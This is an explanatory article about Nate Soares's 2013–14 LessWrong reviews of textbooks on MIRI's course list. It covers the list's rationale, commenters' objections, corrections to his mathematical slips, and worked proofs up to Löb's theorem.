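# Nate Soares's 2013–14 reviews of the MIRI course list

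## What was the MIRI course list, and why did Soares review it?

In 2013 and 2014 Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, worked through a series of textbooks on logic, mathematics and the study of the mind. As he read, he posted reviews under the name So8res on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Most of the books came from a list that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommended to people who might do its kind of research. MIRI was a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of safe advanced AI, and Soares wanted to be able to do that work himself.

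At the time, MIRI called its goal Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, Louie Helm (2013) wrote that he first thought this was a programming problem but came to see it as mostly a math problem. Nobody had yet formalized most of the theory it would need, such as the theory of self-reference and decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose. When people asked him what to study, his short answer was "Go study math and theoretical computer science."

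A colleague at MIRI qualified this in the comments, writing that most of the open problems were still philosophy and that the work consisted of turning them into mathematics and then solving the mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done this when they turned a vague notion of rational choice into the axioms of utility theory, and Claude Shannon had done something similar for information. So MIRI was looking to hire mathematicians and did not yet need programmers.

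Mathematical logic is relevant to AIs that modify themselves. Suppose an AI can rewrite its own code, and accepts a rewrite only after proving that the new version will draw only true conclusions. If the new version reasons from the same axioms as the old one, that proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Such an AI could therefore approve only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own, and it would lose some reasoning power with every rewrite. Helm wrote that a self-improving AI would have to sidestep Gödel's results, and he offered the logic courses as training for anyone who wanted to help find a way to do that.

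### The list

Helm posted the list in the first half of January 2013, after working on it with several MIRI interns. It covered 22 subjects, with courses at four leading universities, online courses, and textbooks for people studying alone. Helm and the interns had read nearly all the textbooks but had taken only a few of the online courses. The list also included a handful of outside recommendations, ranging from a Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality to *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a technical book on a mathematical ideal of an AI. One commenter estimated that the whole list was roughly equivalent to a double major in mathematics and computer science.

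The post was also a recruiting notice. Helm asked anyone who already knew most of the material to get in touch, and said that MIRI rarely heard from such people.

The list began with cognitive science. Helm recommended it because the brain, he said, is the only general-purpose intelligence in existence, so anyone who means to build a mind should know the basics of how it works. The textbook was José Luis Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science*. The next book was *Heuristics and Biases*, a collection of 42 psychology papers on human judgement. Helm argued that people do not notice errors of judgement while making them, and have to learn to correct the ones they can.

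Helm based his programming advice on how efficiently a machine can check a program. In a functional language such as Haskell, a program consists of functions that take inputs and return outputs without changing anything else. In an imperative language such as C++, a program is a series of commands that change stored data. Helm believed these changes, called "side effects", prevent machines from checking imperative programs efficiently, and he hoped the first self-modifying AIs would use functional code. A later course on automated program verification would teach students to prove that their code meets its specification. He included algorithms because AIs will consist of them. He included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, which makes a classical computer the wrong standard for what anyone can compute efficiently.

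Helm's other mathematics recommendations leaned towards discrete topics. He complained that most engineers concentrate on calculus, although modern computation works in separate steps and whole units. He included linear algebra as groundwork for machine learning and much of probability theory; Soares would read Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* for it. Helm considered probability as foundational to AI as logic is to mathematics. He fully endorsed the Bayesian view, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief to be updated on evidence, and dismissed the dominant frequentist school as a set of ad hoc methods that are right only when they agree with Bayesian ones. He then listed machine learning and a standard AI course, but warned that neither contained a general theory of intelligence.

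The logic courses were the closest to MIRI's own research, but Helm gave the least substantial reasons for them. Studying set theory, from Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, would teach readers to capture an intuition in axioms, find what is wrong with them and repair them. Metamathematics, the mathematical study of mathematical systems, was the obvious first step towards getting past incompleteness, though "definitely not the whole answer". For model theory, which studies the structures that make a given set of sentences true, he offered only a joke that when somebody finally solves self-reference, the person at the next desk will compliment her on her model theory. Category theory, with Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* as its text, "could hold the keys" to bringing in tools from other branches of mathematics. These reasons were hunches about what might help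 with an unsolved problem, and Helm didn't claim they were more, but they gave readers little help in deciding where to spend several hundred hours.

### What commenters objected to

Helm's colleague had originally written that the work would probably require inventing "new fundamental math". A commenter asked for a justification, arguing that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems and that it was premature to call any new math "fundamental" while the subject was still in utter confusion. The commenter did accept the practical conclusion that only a mathematical theory would give an accurate enough understanding, and that people without mathematical training were unlikely to produce one. The colleague conceded the point about "fundamental" and deleted the word, but kept the prediction of new math.

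The claims for functional programming started the longest argument. A commenter, jimrandomh, called the passage ideology, denied that the functional/imperative distinction is real, and said that the complexity of a language and the quality of its type system matter more for proving things about programs. Helm granted that language designs lie on a continuum and that a skilfully written imperative program can be easier to check than a bad functional one, but maintained that functional style does better in the average case and in the best case. Others objected that a language like Haskell hides the order in which things happen, which a person needs to know to find a bug. The reply was that functional programming doesn't require Haskell's delayed evaluation, and that functions with no side effects are easier to test.

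Helm's fallback argument seems better than his original one. A typical mathematics or computer science student takes many programming courses but none in functional programming, so if the list has room for only one programming course, it might as well be a functional one. This argument holds even if jimrandomh was right about the languages.

Several readers pointed to gaps. One said the list was missing game theory, social choice and mechanism design, which an AI would need if it dealt with other agents or tried to combine many people's preferences. That commenter suggested four textbooks. The post does mention game theory in a closing line of things to "also look into", alongside decision theory and deep learning, but gives no course, book or reason for it. Months later, a commenter on Soares's *Book Review* of *Naïve Set Theory* again proposed adding game theory, along with causality and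 Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data).

Another reader wanted the list to include the empirical study of human values, arguing that nobody can idealize human morality without knowing how people actually make moral decisions. Helm replied that he had searched the course catalogues and found most philosophy and psychology courses "so horribly wrong" that he could not recommend them. He sent people to the Sequences instead, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, though he admitted that recommending a blog made MIRI look crazy to outsiders.

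A computer science graduate thought the list had too much computing for the current stage of research, and suggested replacing a course or two with cryptography. This was because cryptographers also try to prove that systems are safe, and their record shows how far "provable security" gets after thousands of mathematician-years.

Richard Loosemore rejected the premise. He argued that no known method of controlling an AI's motivation stays stable once its goals become abstract enough to drive a general intelligence. He thought a workable design would instead balance a very large number of weak constraints. Such a system might well be friendly, but it would be too complex for anyone to prove so, which would make mathematics useless for the task. His comment only summarized a longer argument from his papers, so commenters never tested it. If correct, it was the only objection that would have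 invalidated the whole list rather than one or two entries.

Commenters also discussed how hard the books should be. One asked why Helm recommended Kenneth Rosen's *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications* when its Amazon reviews were so poor. Helm recalled that whoever suggested it had seen its impenetrability as an advantage, because the list's readers would mostly be geniuses and the harder book would serve the brightest of them better in the long run. Someone replied that clever people can get through harder texts at a given level of training, but may still learn more by taking the easier text first. Another commenter agreed, and added that a difficult book is far more manageable in a classroom, with a teacher and other students to ask, than alone at home.

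Helm had probably misremembered the book. Another commenter described Rosen's book as clear, elementary and, if anything, much too wordy, and guessed that the bad reviews came from students who were new to proofs. Helm had said he would gladly switch to something more accessible if LessWrong could agree on a replacement. The general question stayed open, and it mattered most to readers with no course to attend, for whom Helm had included textbooks.

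### Soares in August 2013

Soares was one of those readers. When he started on the list in August 2013, he had degrees in computer science and economics and a job at Google. He had taken two mathematics classes at university and had never formally studied logic, but he had been learning Haskell and physics in his free time. In the Halmos review he called his mathematical background "moderately strong", mentioning analysis, type theory and group theory, though model theory was new to him.

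Soares said his main aim was to become capable of working on open problems in Friendly AI. His second was to provide useful data to other readers and to the people who maintained the list. Because he could describe only his own experience, he asked others to add their reactions and suggest alternatives. He also offered to help anyone stuck on a book he had reviewed, since he found that teaching a subject improved his own grasp of it.

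Readers reasonably asked Soares whether the list deserved this much trust. When So8res (2013) reviewed Pierce's category theory text in *Book Review*, one reader asked what the book had to do with Friendly AI. Another answered by pasting in Helm's own paragraph about category theory, which isn't independent evidence that the book belonged on the list.

In October 2013 a reader pressed Soares harder, asking why he thought this particular set of books would get him to his goal, other than because the list implied it. The reader wrote that the list might give some initial direction to a person who knew little, but that it was too sparse and arbitrary to use without heavy changes, and that Soares, judging by his reviews, was past that stage.

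Soares replied that he assumed the list was somewhat relevant, since MIRI ran the research and maintained the list for this purpose, and that he was not treating it as sacred. This is a weak defence of the list, but it does describe what he was doing. Several people had already told him that the books most relevant to MIRI's current research were not on it, and he was collecting suggestions from people close to that research. He was also reading out of order. He had studied category theory and set theory as warm-ups for model theory, and afterwards he planned to read texts on provability recommended by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director. In the Halmos review he offered a "wild guess" that logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more in AI research than set theory.

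### The posts in order

The order of the posts shows that Soares moved away from the list as he got closer to the research, then returned to the list. During the same period, he also posted about how he studied.

1. **By mid-September 2013:** *Book Review* of *Heuristics and Biases*. On the list, and the first book he picked up.
2. **By mid-September 2013:** *Book Review* of Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science*. On the list, in first place; he advised against reading it.
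3. **19 September 2013:** So8res on Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*. On the list.
4. **Late September or October 2013:** *Book Review* of Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*. On the list.
5. **Autumn 2013:** *Mental Context for Model Theory* and its sequel, *Very Basic Model Theory*. These explain the subject and do not review a book. He wrote them while reading *Model Theory*, by C. C. Chang and H. Jerome Keisler, which was on the list and which he left unfinished.
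6. **Late 2013:** *Book Review* of *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey. Not on the list; Muehlhauser had suggested it as a way into provability logic.
7. **February 2014:** *Book Review* of Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*. On the list, and the last review in the series.

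## What did the reviews say about the books?

In most of the reviews, Soares summarized the book chapter by chapter, listed his complaints, and then said who should read it, which chapters they should read, and whether it belonged on the course list. He usually described his own background, because he thought a mathematics textbook's usefulness depends heavily on how much mathematics the reader already knows.

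### The two psychology books

Soares called *Heuristics and Biases* "dry like old sand", but wrote that nothing so dry had ever blown his mind. He summarized all 42 papers. In one study, people rated a 20% chance of winning $9 as a worse bet than the same chance combined with an 80% chance of losing five cents. The second bet is strictly worse, but $9 looks like a lot of money next to a five-cent loss.

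Another paper found that people mostly notice the strength of evidence (how well it fits a hypothesis) rather than its weight (how much of it there is). They treat five heads in five flips as better evidence of a biased coin than 550 heads in 1,000 flips, even though a fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of giving the first result and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving at least 550 heads in 1,000 flips. Soares advised readers to set aside their first intuitive probability, think about the base rate and the amount of evidence, and only then take the intuition into account.

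His summaries contain a few slips. He wrote that doctors wrongly trust tests with low false positive rates "despite high base rates", but the problem arises when base rates are low. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce about ten false positives and one true positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. He also used "affect heuristic" for the habit of concluding that someone who acts anxious is an anxious person, which psychologists call correspondence bias. The affect heuristic is judging things by how good or bad they feel, as in the $9 bet.

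Soares marked 17 papers as the most worthwhile for people who had read the Sequences. A commenter had a list of 12, chosen as the most important for improving human thinking, and noticed that the two lists overlapped about as much as they would by chance. They share four papers (2, 9, 29 and 40), and random choice would give about 4.9 (17 × 12 / 42). Soares explained that he had picked the papers that surprised him or taught him something new, and had assumed his readers already knew the famous biases. He would have given newcomers a very different list, so the low overlap is weak evidence about the papers' quality.

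Soares's favourite chapter was *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 2012), which compares experts with formulas. It calls a judgement clinical when a person combines the information in their head, and actuarial when it rests only on statistical relations between the data and the outcome. According to Soares, a rule for classifying psychoses was right 82% of the time, while the average expert was right 69% of the time and no expert exceeded 75%.

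These figures seem to be wrong. The same three psychologists published an article with the same title and opening in *Science* in 1989. In that article, the rule for telling psychosis from neurosis was right in 70% of cases, compared with 62% for the average of 29 judges and 67% for the best. Soares's numbers look more like those from another study in the article, on progressive brain disease, where a rule identified 83% of cases and experienced clinicians who had seen its results identified 75%. He had lent out his copy of the book a few days before writing, so he may have relied on memory. In both studies, the experts did worse than the rule even when they knew its answer, so his main point holds.

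### The hot hand

Soares also marked the chapter on the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. His summary was that people see streaks in purely random data. In the 1985 research behind the chapter, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky went further, finding no sign that players shoot better after a run of hits and concluding that the hot hand was an illusion.

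Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a bias in the way the 1985 study measured this. They explain it with a fair coin. Flip it three times, write down the result of every flip that comes right after a head, and work out the proportion of heads among the results you wrote down. Two of the eight possible sequences (TTT and TTH) give nothing to write down. The other six give these proportions:

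| Sequence | Flips written down | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average proportion is 5/12, less than 1/2, although the coin is fair. If you pool all eight flips in the middle column, half are heads. The bias appears because the average counts each sequence equally, even though the sequences with the most heads contribute the most flips.

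The effect is larger for longer streaks. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is only about 35%. So a player who shoots equally well after hits and after misses scores higher on this measure than a random shooter would. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, they found significant streak shooting in the 1985 data, with large effects.

This did not settle the question. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) suggests a more cautious reading, in which the evidence remains uncertain even after the correction. *The Hot Hand and Its Effect on the NBA* (2020) found no hot hand in field play and only weak evidence of one in free throws. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) still calls the evidence mixed, though its model suggests a hot hand in handball penalty throws.

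Soares's narrower point can still hold, since people may see streaks in random data even if real streaks also exist. But according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the hot-hand research was also one of the main supports for the "law of small numbers", the idea that people overestimate how closely small samples resemble the population they come from. Soares mentioned that idea in his summary of the paper on evidence.

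He had also made a game of thinking up alternative explanations for the studies as he read, and reported that follow-up experiments in the book ruled out 95% of them. That is a good way to read psychology papers, but it wouldn't have caught a statistical error that specialists had missed for about thirty years.

### *Cognitive Science*

Soares's *Book Review* of Bermúdez's *Cognitive Science* was the most negative of the series. He found the book too elementary (one exercise was "Give a truth table for OR") and objected that Bermúdez took silly ideas seriously. One example was philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness. Soares also wanted more data and fewer summaries of debates, and complained that Bermúdez would argue one side and then decline to draw a conclusion.

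Soares did learn some things from the book. He had once heard that babies experience the world as sensory chaos, and the book corrected this with experiments in which babies look longer at videos that defy physics. He also learned the idea of "fuzzy symbols": a neural network can represent something partially or approximately, while one misplaced symbol breaks a strict symbolic system.

Soares asked for a better book. A commenter who had long recommended Bermúdez to beginners offered to update the list if anyone could suggest one. The commenter then skimmed an alternative and decided Soares would dislike it even more. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, argued that the field is too broad for any single textbook and suggested separate introductions to subjects such as cognitive psychology and perception. Soares thought this was probably right. By January 2014 he had concluded that neither psychology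 book was particularly relevant to MIRI's current research, though *Heuristics and Biases* had been useful to him personally.

### Category theory and linear algebra

Soares liked Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, a book of about 80 pages. Category theory studies objects and the arrows between them, ignoring what the objects are made of. In his *Book Review*, he recommended the first two chapters to motivated readers who already knew some functional programming or set theory. He said most of the benefit came from the exercises, and that the first five alone corrected several of his misconceptions.

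One commenter who had worked through the book disagreed, and called it "cargo-cult" to recommend it to anyone who wants to program AI or anything else. Others doubted that people can learn the subject before they know the algebra and topology its examples come from. Soares had met some of the ideas through Haskell, so his good experience is weak evidence about how readers without that preparation would find the book.

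He also got two terms wrong. He wrote that Pierce mentions "pushforwards", but the counterpart of a pullback is a pushout. He was surprised that the book leaves out "representation theory", which is mainly about describing algebraic structures with matrices. He probably meant representability, a central idea in category theory that Pierce says is beyond the scope of the book.

Soares endorsed Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* more clearly. He could already do the standard calculations, but in his *Book Review* he described his college learning as "memorizing passwords". He learned from the book why the methods work, for instance that a linear map is determined by what it does to basis vectors and that a matrix records those results. He thought the book deserved its place on the list and found chapters 3, 5 and 6 the most helpful.

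Two of his definitions need correcting. He described an invariant subspace as one that an operator maps to a scalar multiple of itself, but the operator only has to keep every vector in the subspace somewhere in the subspace. Rotating space around a vertical axis turns the vectors in the horizontal plane but keeps them in the plane, so the plane is invariant. He also wrote that Jordan form, an especially simple kind of matrix, is available for nilpotent operators, which become zero when you apply them enough times, but every operator on a finite-dimensional complex vector space has a Jordan form.

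A later commenter said that Axler's third edition has more examples and puts exercises after every section, which makes it easier for less experienced readers. Another, who had used the book in a university course, said students need more practice with calculations than it provides.

### *Naïve Set Theory*

Soares was pleased with Halmos's book overall, but he listed four complaints in his *Book Review*. The book was written in 1960, so it lacks important later results and uses an older style of proof. Its notation is inconsistent, which Halmos points out and then accepts. Its proofs are mostly in English, without the symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all").

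Soares's last complaint was that Halmos presents axioms as facts, whereas Soares thought of them as tools for specifying what you are talking about. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether the axiom of choice applies to what you are studying, and what changes if you assume it, than whether it is true. For example, assuming it lets you prove Zorn's lemma, that a partially ordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound. Soares wanted Halmos to explain what each axiom "cost and what it bought", and to discuss weaker versions.

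One commenter replied that set theorists commonly treat axioms as facts, and that many see the axioms as describing a single intuitive idea of a set. If so, Soares was partly objecting to a philosophy of mathematics. But a textbook could still show which theorems depend on which axioms, whether or not its author believes the axioms are true.

Other readers answered the complaint about English proofs. They pointed out that mathematicians usually avoid logical symbols in published work unless they are writing in a formal system, and one said the book wouldn't be "naive" set theory if Halmos had set up a formal system. Soares hadn't known that "naive" could mean "not formal" here.

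Another reader said "naive" means assuming that any condition you want to use defines a set, and hoping this causes no trouble. Bertrand Russell showed that it can, with the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it isn't. But Halmos's book is naive mainly in its informal language. The second meaning doesn't fit it very well, because his axiom of specification only lets you pick out members of a set you already have, which blocks the paradox.

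Soares thought a short book at the level of Halmos's book on set theory was enough, because he guessed that other subjects mattered more for AI research. He suggested replacing Halmos if someone could find a similarly short book from the previous twenty years. A reader proposed *Basic Set Theory* (2002, 116 pages), by A. Shen and N. K. Vereshchagin. *Basic Set Theory* first proves that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. It then uses this result to prove Zorn's lemma in a few lines, where Halmos needs two pages.

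### *Computability and Logic*

Soares found *Computability and Logic* a disappointing introduction to provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, because the chapter on it felt rushed. He already knew much of the rest of the book and had planned to skim it, but he enjoyed it enough to slow down.

Soares's *Book Review* recommends chapters 1–8, on computation, to almost everyone, and chapters 9–18 to people who want to understand incompleteness properly. He considered the remaining chapters optional. He wanted MIRI to add the book to the list because it takes beginners to Löb's theorem at an easy pace and would have made *Model Theory* easier.

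A commenter asked what the book would add to two already on the list that seemed to cover the same ground, Cutland's *Computability* and Mendelson's *Introduction to Mathematical Logic*. Soares admitted he hadn't read those yet, so his case for adding the book was incomplete, although he had good reasons for liking it. Another reader had given up at the first exercise, so the book may be hard for some.

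The review also contains a mathematical error. Soares lists four things as the "primitive recursive" functions: zero, successor (adding 1), identity (returning one of the inputs) and composition (feeding the output of one function into another). He leaves out the operation that gives these functions their name. Primitive recursion defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting from each value to the next. Addition is the simplest example:

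- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

To work out 3 + 2, you start with 3 + 0 = 3 and apply the second rule twice, getting 4 and then 5. Without primitive recursion, the first four items on Soares's list can only produce constants and functions that add a fixed number to one input, so they can't add two inputs together. His fifth item, minimization, searches for the smallest number that makes a function return 0, and it doesn't make this addition possible either. With primitive recursion included, the full set gives exactly the functions that a computer can calculate, which was one of Soares's favourite results in mathematics.

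### From diagonalization to Löb's theorem

The book's main tool is diagonalization. Suppose someone claims to have a list of all sets of natural numbers, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. We can build a new set D that contains each number n exactly when Sₙ doesn't. D differs from every Sₙ on whether it contains n, so it isn't on the list.

The same trick shows that no program can always determine whether other programs will eventually stop. If one could, you could use it to write a program that takes another program's code, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. Your program would then stop when run on its own code exactly if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

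Diagonalization in arithmetic starts by giving each formula F a code number, written 'F'. For any formula A(x) that expresses a property of numbers, the goal is to find a sentence G that is equivalent to A('G'), so that G in effect says that it has the property itself.

1. Let d be the function that takes the code number of a formula F(x) and returns the code number of F('F'), the sentence you get by applying the formula to its own code number.
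2. A computer can calculate d, so arithmetic can express it. That means there is a formula B(x) that means "d(x) has property A".
3. Let G be the sentence B('B'). It means "d('B') has property A".
4. By the definition of d, d('B') is the code number of B('B'), which is G. So G is equivalent to A('G').

Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can prove this equivalence. If A means "is not provable in PA", then G amounts to "G is not provable in PA". If PA proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

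Löb's theorem uses the same method. Write □P for "P is provable in PA". The theorem is that if PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), then PA proves P. The proof needs three facts about PA:

- **Fact 1:** if PA proves a sentence X, it also proves □X.
- **Fact 2:** PA proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- **Fact 3:** PA proves □X → □□X.

Assume PA proves □P → P. By diagonalization, there is a sentence S such that PA proves S ↔ (□S → P). In effect, S means "if I am provable, then P". PA can then prove each of the following:

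1. S → (□S → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → P)), from line 1 and Fact 1.
3. □S → □(□S → P), from line 2 and Fact 2.
4. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 3 and Fact 2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by Fact 3.
6. □S → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
8. S, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □S, from line 8 and Fact 1.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

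Gödel's result about consistency follows if you let P be a false sentence such as 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that PA never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA could prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

Soares singled out this chapter as relevant to MIRI's recent work. Löb's theorem makes the problem with self-modifying AIs more specific. If an AI and its successor both reason with Peano arithmetic, the AI can prove "if my successor proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove.

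## How did Soares study, and what did he advise?

Soares studied from 11 August to 12 December 2013 while working full time at Google. He finished five textbooks and left two half read, Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory* and *The Logic of Provability*. Soares (2014) estimated in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that all this took slightly less than 500 hours.

His weekly figures support that total. He studied 30–40 hours a week, except in November, when he managed 5–15. With about 13 weeks outside November and four in it, that comes to roughly 420 to 600 hours.

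It is less clear whether the 500 hours are time he set aside or time he actually studied. He reported elsewhere that he spent only 30–50% of the time he set aside for *Model Theory* studying, and guessed that his usual figure was about 80%. If the 500 hours are time set aside, he probably studied for about 360 of them.

### The routine

On a normal weekday, Soares studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. On a weekend day he studied for 8 to 12 hours, on and off. He averaged six days a week. He made the time mostly by dropping side projects, which had taken up about as many hours for years. But he found three hours of learning logic far more tiring than three hours of tinkering with code.

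Soares read the textbook, did the exercises, and rewrote the hard parts in his own words. If he couldn't do an exercise, he put it aside and came back to it later. If that failed, he restated the problem and all the relevant material. Even when this didn't solve the problem, it helped him find what was confusing him, so he could ask about it on a mathematics question-and-answer site. He skipped exercises when he was convinced that they were tedious and that he knew the material.

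When Soares finished a book, he started the next one immediately. He usually drafted the review of the finished book on the following Sunday, then edited it on weekday mornings and studied the new book in the evenings. He also summarized two MIRI papers. He found that writing summaries fixed the material in his memory and stopped him from glossing over things.

Research on learning supports parts of this routine. In *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques*, John Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) rated practice testing highly, which favours doing the exercises. They rated summarizing low, partly because many students need training to do it well. But Soares also tried to explain why each result mattered, which has better evidence behind it. In *Inducing Self-Explanation*, Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 64 research reports and found that students who explained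 the material to themselves scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who didn't.

### What it cost him

Soares had less focus and willpower left for his job, and his performance there fell from "exemplary" to "good". He didn't want to accept that for long, so he planned to slow down.

He was also under far more stress than usual. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. On some days, usually just before a planned break, he became mentally exhausted and obstinate. He couldn't tell whether the stress came from months of studying or from other things going on at the time. In November he took part in National Novel Writing Month, and before MIRI's December workshop he worried that he would embarrass himself.

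Soares thought his social life hardly suffered, but his circumstances helped. He lived with two close friends, and his partner had a full-time job and full-time studies, so the couple already worked around a tight schedule. He had also warned his friends that he would be tense. He advised others to tell people what they are doing, for support and because it is harder to give up on a public goal. People with less free time or less patient friends would probably find that their social lives suffer more.

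### Three weeks with *Model Theory*

Soares started *Model Theory* after his first four reviews and a week off, and put it aside three weeks later, less than halfway through. It contained the first textbook chapter he had read that made no sense to him at all. In *On learning difficult things*, he wrote that the books on category theory and set theory had left him overconfident. He was familiar with logic but had never practised it, and he thought he should have read a logic textbook first.

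The choice of book may have made this worse. Doets's *Basic Model Theory* calls Chang and Keisler's book the "bible" of its subject, but a standard reference is not always a good introduction. A commenter on Soares's follow-up post, *Very basic model theory*, thought Chang and Keisler's book was dated and suggested newer textbooks by Hodges, Marker and Poizat. The commenter considered Marker's the closest to current research, and a Dartmouth reading list also recommends it as "well-organized and readable".

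Soares explained what had confused him in *Mental Context for Model Theory*. He said that a beginner has to keep four things apart: a logic, a language, a theory and a model. One reader illustrated them with a small example from algebra:

| Term | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | General symbols, with rules for building and manipulating sentences | First-order logic, which has "and", "not", "for every", "there exists" and = |
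| Language | The symbols for a particular subject | + and 0 |
| Theory | A set of sentences in that language | The four axioms below, with everything that follows from them |
| Model | A structure in which every sentence of the theory is true | The integers, or the rational numbers (fractions), under addition |

The axioms are:

- x + 0 = 0 + x = x
- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- For every x there is a y such that x + y = y + x = 0

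The sentence "for every x there is a y with y + y + y = x" is true of the rational numbers, because y can be x/3, but false of the integers, because no y works when x is 1.

Anything you can prove from the axioms is true in every model of them. So if a sentence is true in some models and false in others, the axioms can't prove it or its negation. But within any one model, every sentence is either true or false. This last point repeatedly confused Soares, because he was used to thinking of functions as giving no answer for some inputs.

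### What is a model?

Soares had written that a model is a structure that assigns a truth value to each sentence. A reader objected that this describes something a model does but doesn't define a model. The reader gave the example of the real numbers and the rational numbers, which are different models even though they agree on every sentence you can write with + and 0.

You can tell the real numbers from the rational numbers if you add multiplication and 1 to the language. "There is an x with x × x = 1 + 1" is true of the real numbers, where x can be √2, and false of the rational numbers.

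Soares thanked the reader and edited the post, but he said he thought of a model as anything that interprets the sentences properly, and of a set of objects as one way to represent it. He accepted that the reader's view was more standard. The reader then asked how Soares could talk about the size of a model in his follow-up post, since a rule for assigning truth values doesn't have a size. Soares edited the post again and admitted that the follow-up was "pretty sloppy".

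I think the reader was right about first-order logic, but Soares's description works for propositional logic, the simpler system he covered first in the follow-up. Propositional logic builds sentences from basic statements using "and" and "not". A model only has to specify which basic statements are true, because that settles the truth of every other sentence. In first-order logic, a sentence can start with "for every x", so a model must also specify which objects x can stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* defines an interpretation as the missing information about what a sentence's words mean, and a model of the sentence as an interpretation that makes it true. For a sentence about every x, that information has to include the objects x can stand for.

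### Why arithmetic has unintended models

The follow-up post covers two theorems about first-order logic. By the completeness theorem, a theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all of its models, so every consistent theory has a model.

This is compatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because his unprovable sentence G is true of the ordinary numbers but false in some other model of Peano arithmetic (PA).

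The compactness theorem is that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset has one. This is because a proof has finitely many steps, so if you could derive a contradiction from the whole set, you could derive it from the finitely many sentences the proof uses.

Soares used compactness to show that if a theory has arbitrarily large finite models, it also has an infinite one:

1. Add infinitely many new names (c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on) to the language, and add sentences saying that they all refer to different objects.
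2. Any finite part of this larger set mentions only finitely many of the new names.
3. The theory has a finite model with enough objects to give each of those names a different one, so this finite part has a model.
4. By compactness, the whole set has a model, which must be infinite.

A similar argument with more names shows that arithmetic has models of every infinite size. Soares gave this as the reason first-order logic can't single out the ordinary numbers.

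Even if you could limit the size of PA's models, you couldn't rule out all the unintended ones. Suppose you add a name c to PA, with the sentences c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite part of this set if c is large enough, so the whole set has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number. Some models like this have no more objects than there are ordinary numbers, so a limit on size wouldn't exclude them.

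Soares ended the post by guaranteeing that he had misunderstood some things, and he asked readers to point out his mistakes.

### The right to use a name

*Mental Context for Model Theory* also has some advice for reading any mathematics textbook. Soares used to get bored when teachers said obvious things, such as that x ≤ x. He later realized that these statements justify the name or symbol. Suppose you have some relation R. You are entitled to write it as ≤ only after you know three things:

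- Every x has the relation R to itself.
- If x has the relation to y and y has it to x, then x and y are the same.
- If x has the relation to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z.

When a textbook makes a point that seems too obvious to mention, Soares suggested checking whether it justifies a name. Early in *Model Theory*, for example, Chang and Keisler specify that "φ ∧ ψ" is true in a model exactly when φ and ψ are both true in it, which is what makes ∧ mean "and".

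A commenter who was about to start teaching compared this to checking that a definition works. You can define max(X) as the largest number in X, but if X is the set of all positive integers, there is no such number.

Other readers said that the axioms can look arbitrary if the name comes last. A professor had frustrated one of them by talking about "special groups" for some time before revealing that they were the "normal groups" the reader already knew. Soares replied that his advice applies only when a name strongly suggests particular behaviour, which "normal" doesn't. He suggested starting with the intuitive idea, working out which properties it needs, and only then using the name.

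Soares made a mistake of this kind himself when he used Euclid's geometry to introduce model theory. He wrote that Euclid's fifth postulate means that parallel lines do not intersect. A commenter pointed out that parallel lines never intersect by definition. Another explained that the postulate is equivalent to the claim that, for any line and any point not on it, only one parallel line passes through the point. The other four postulates already guarantee at least one.

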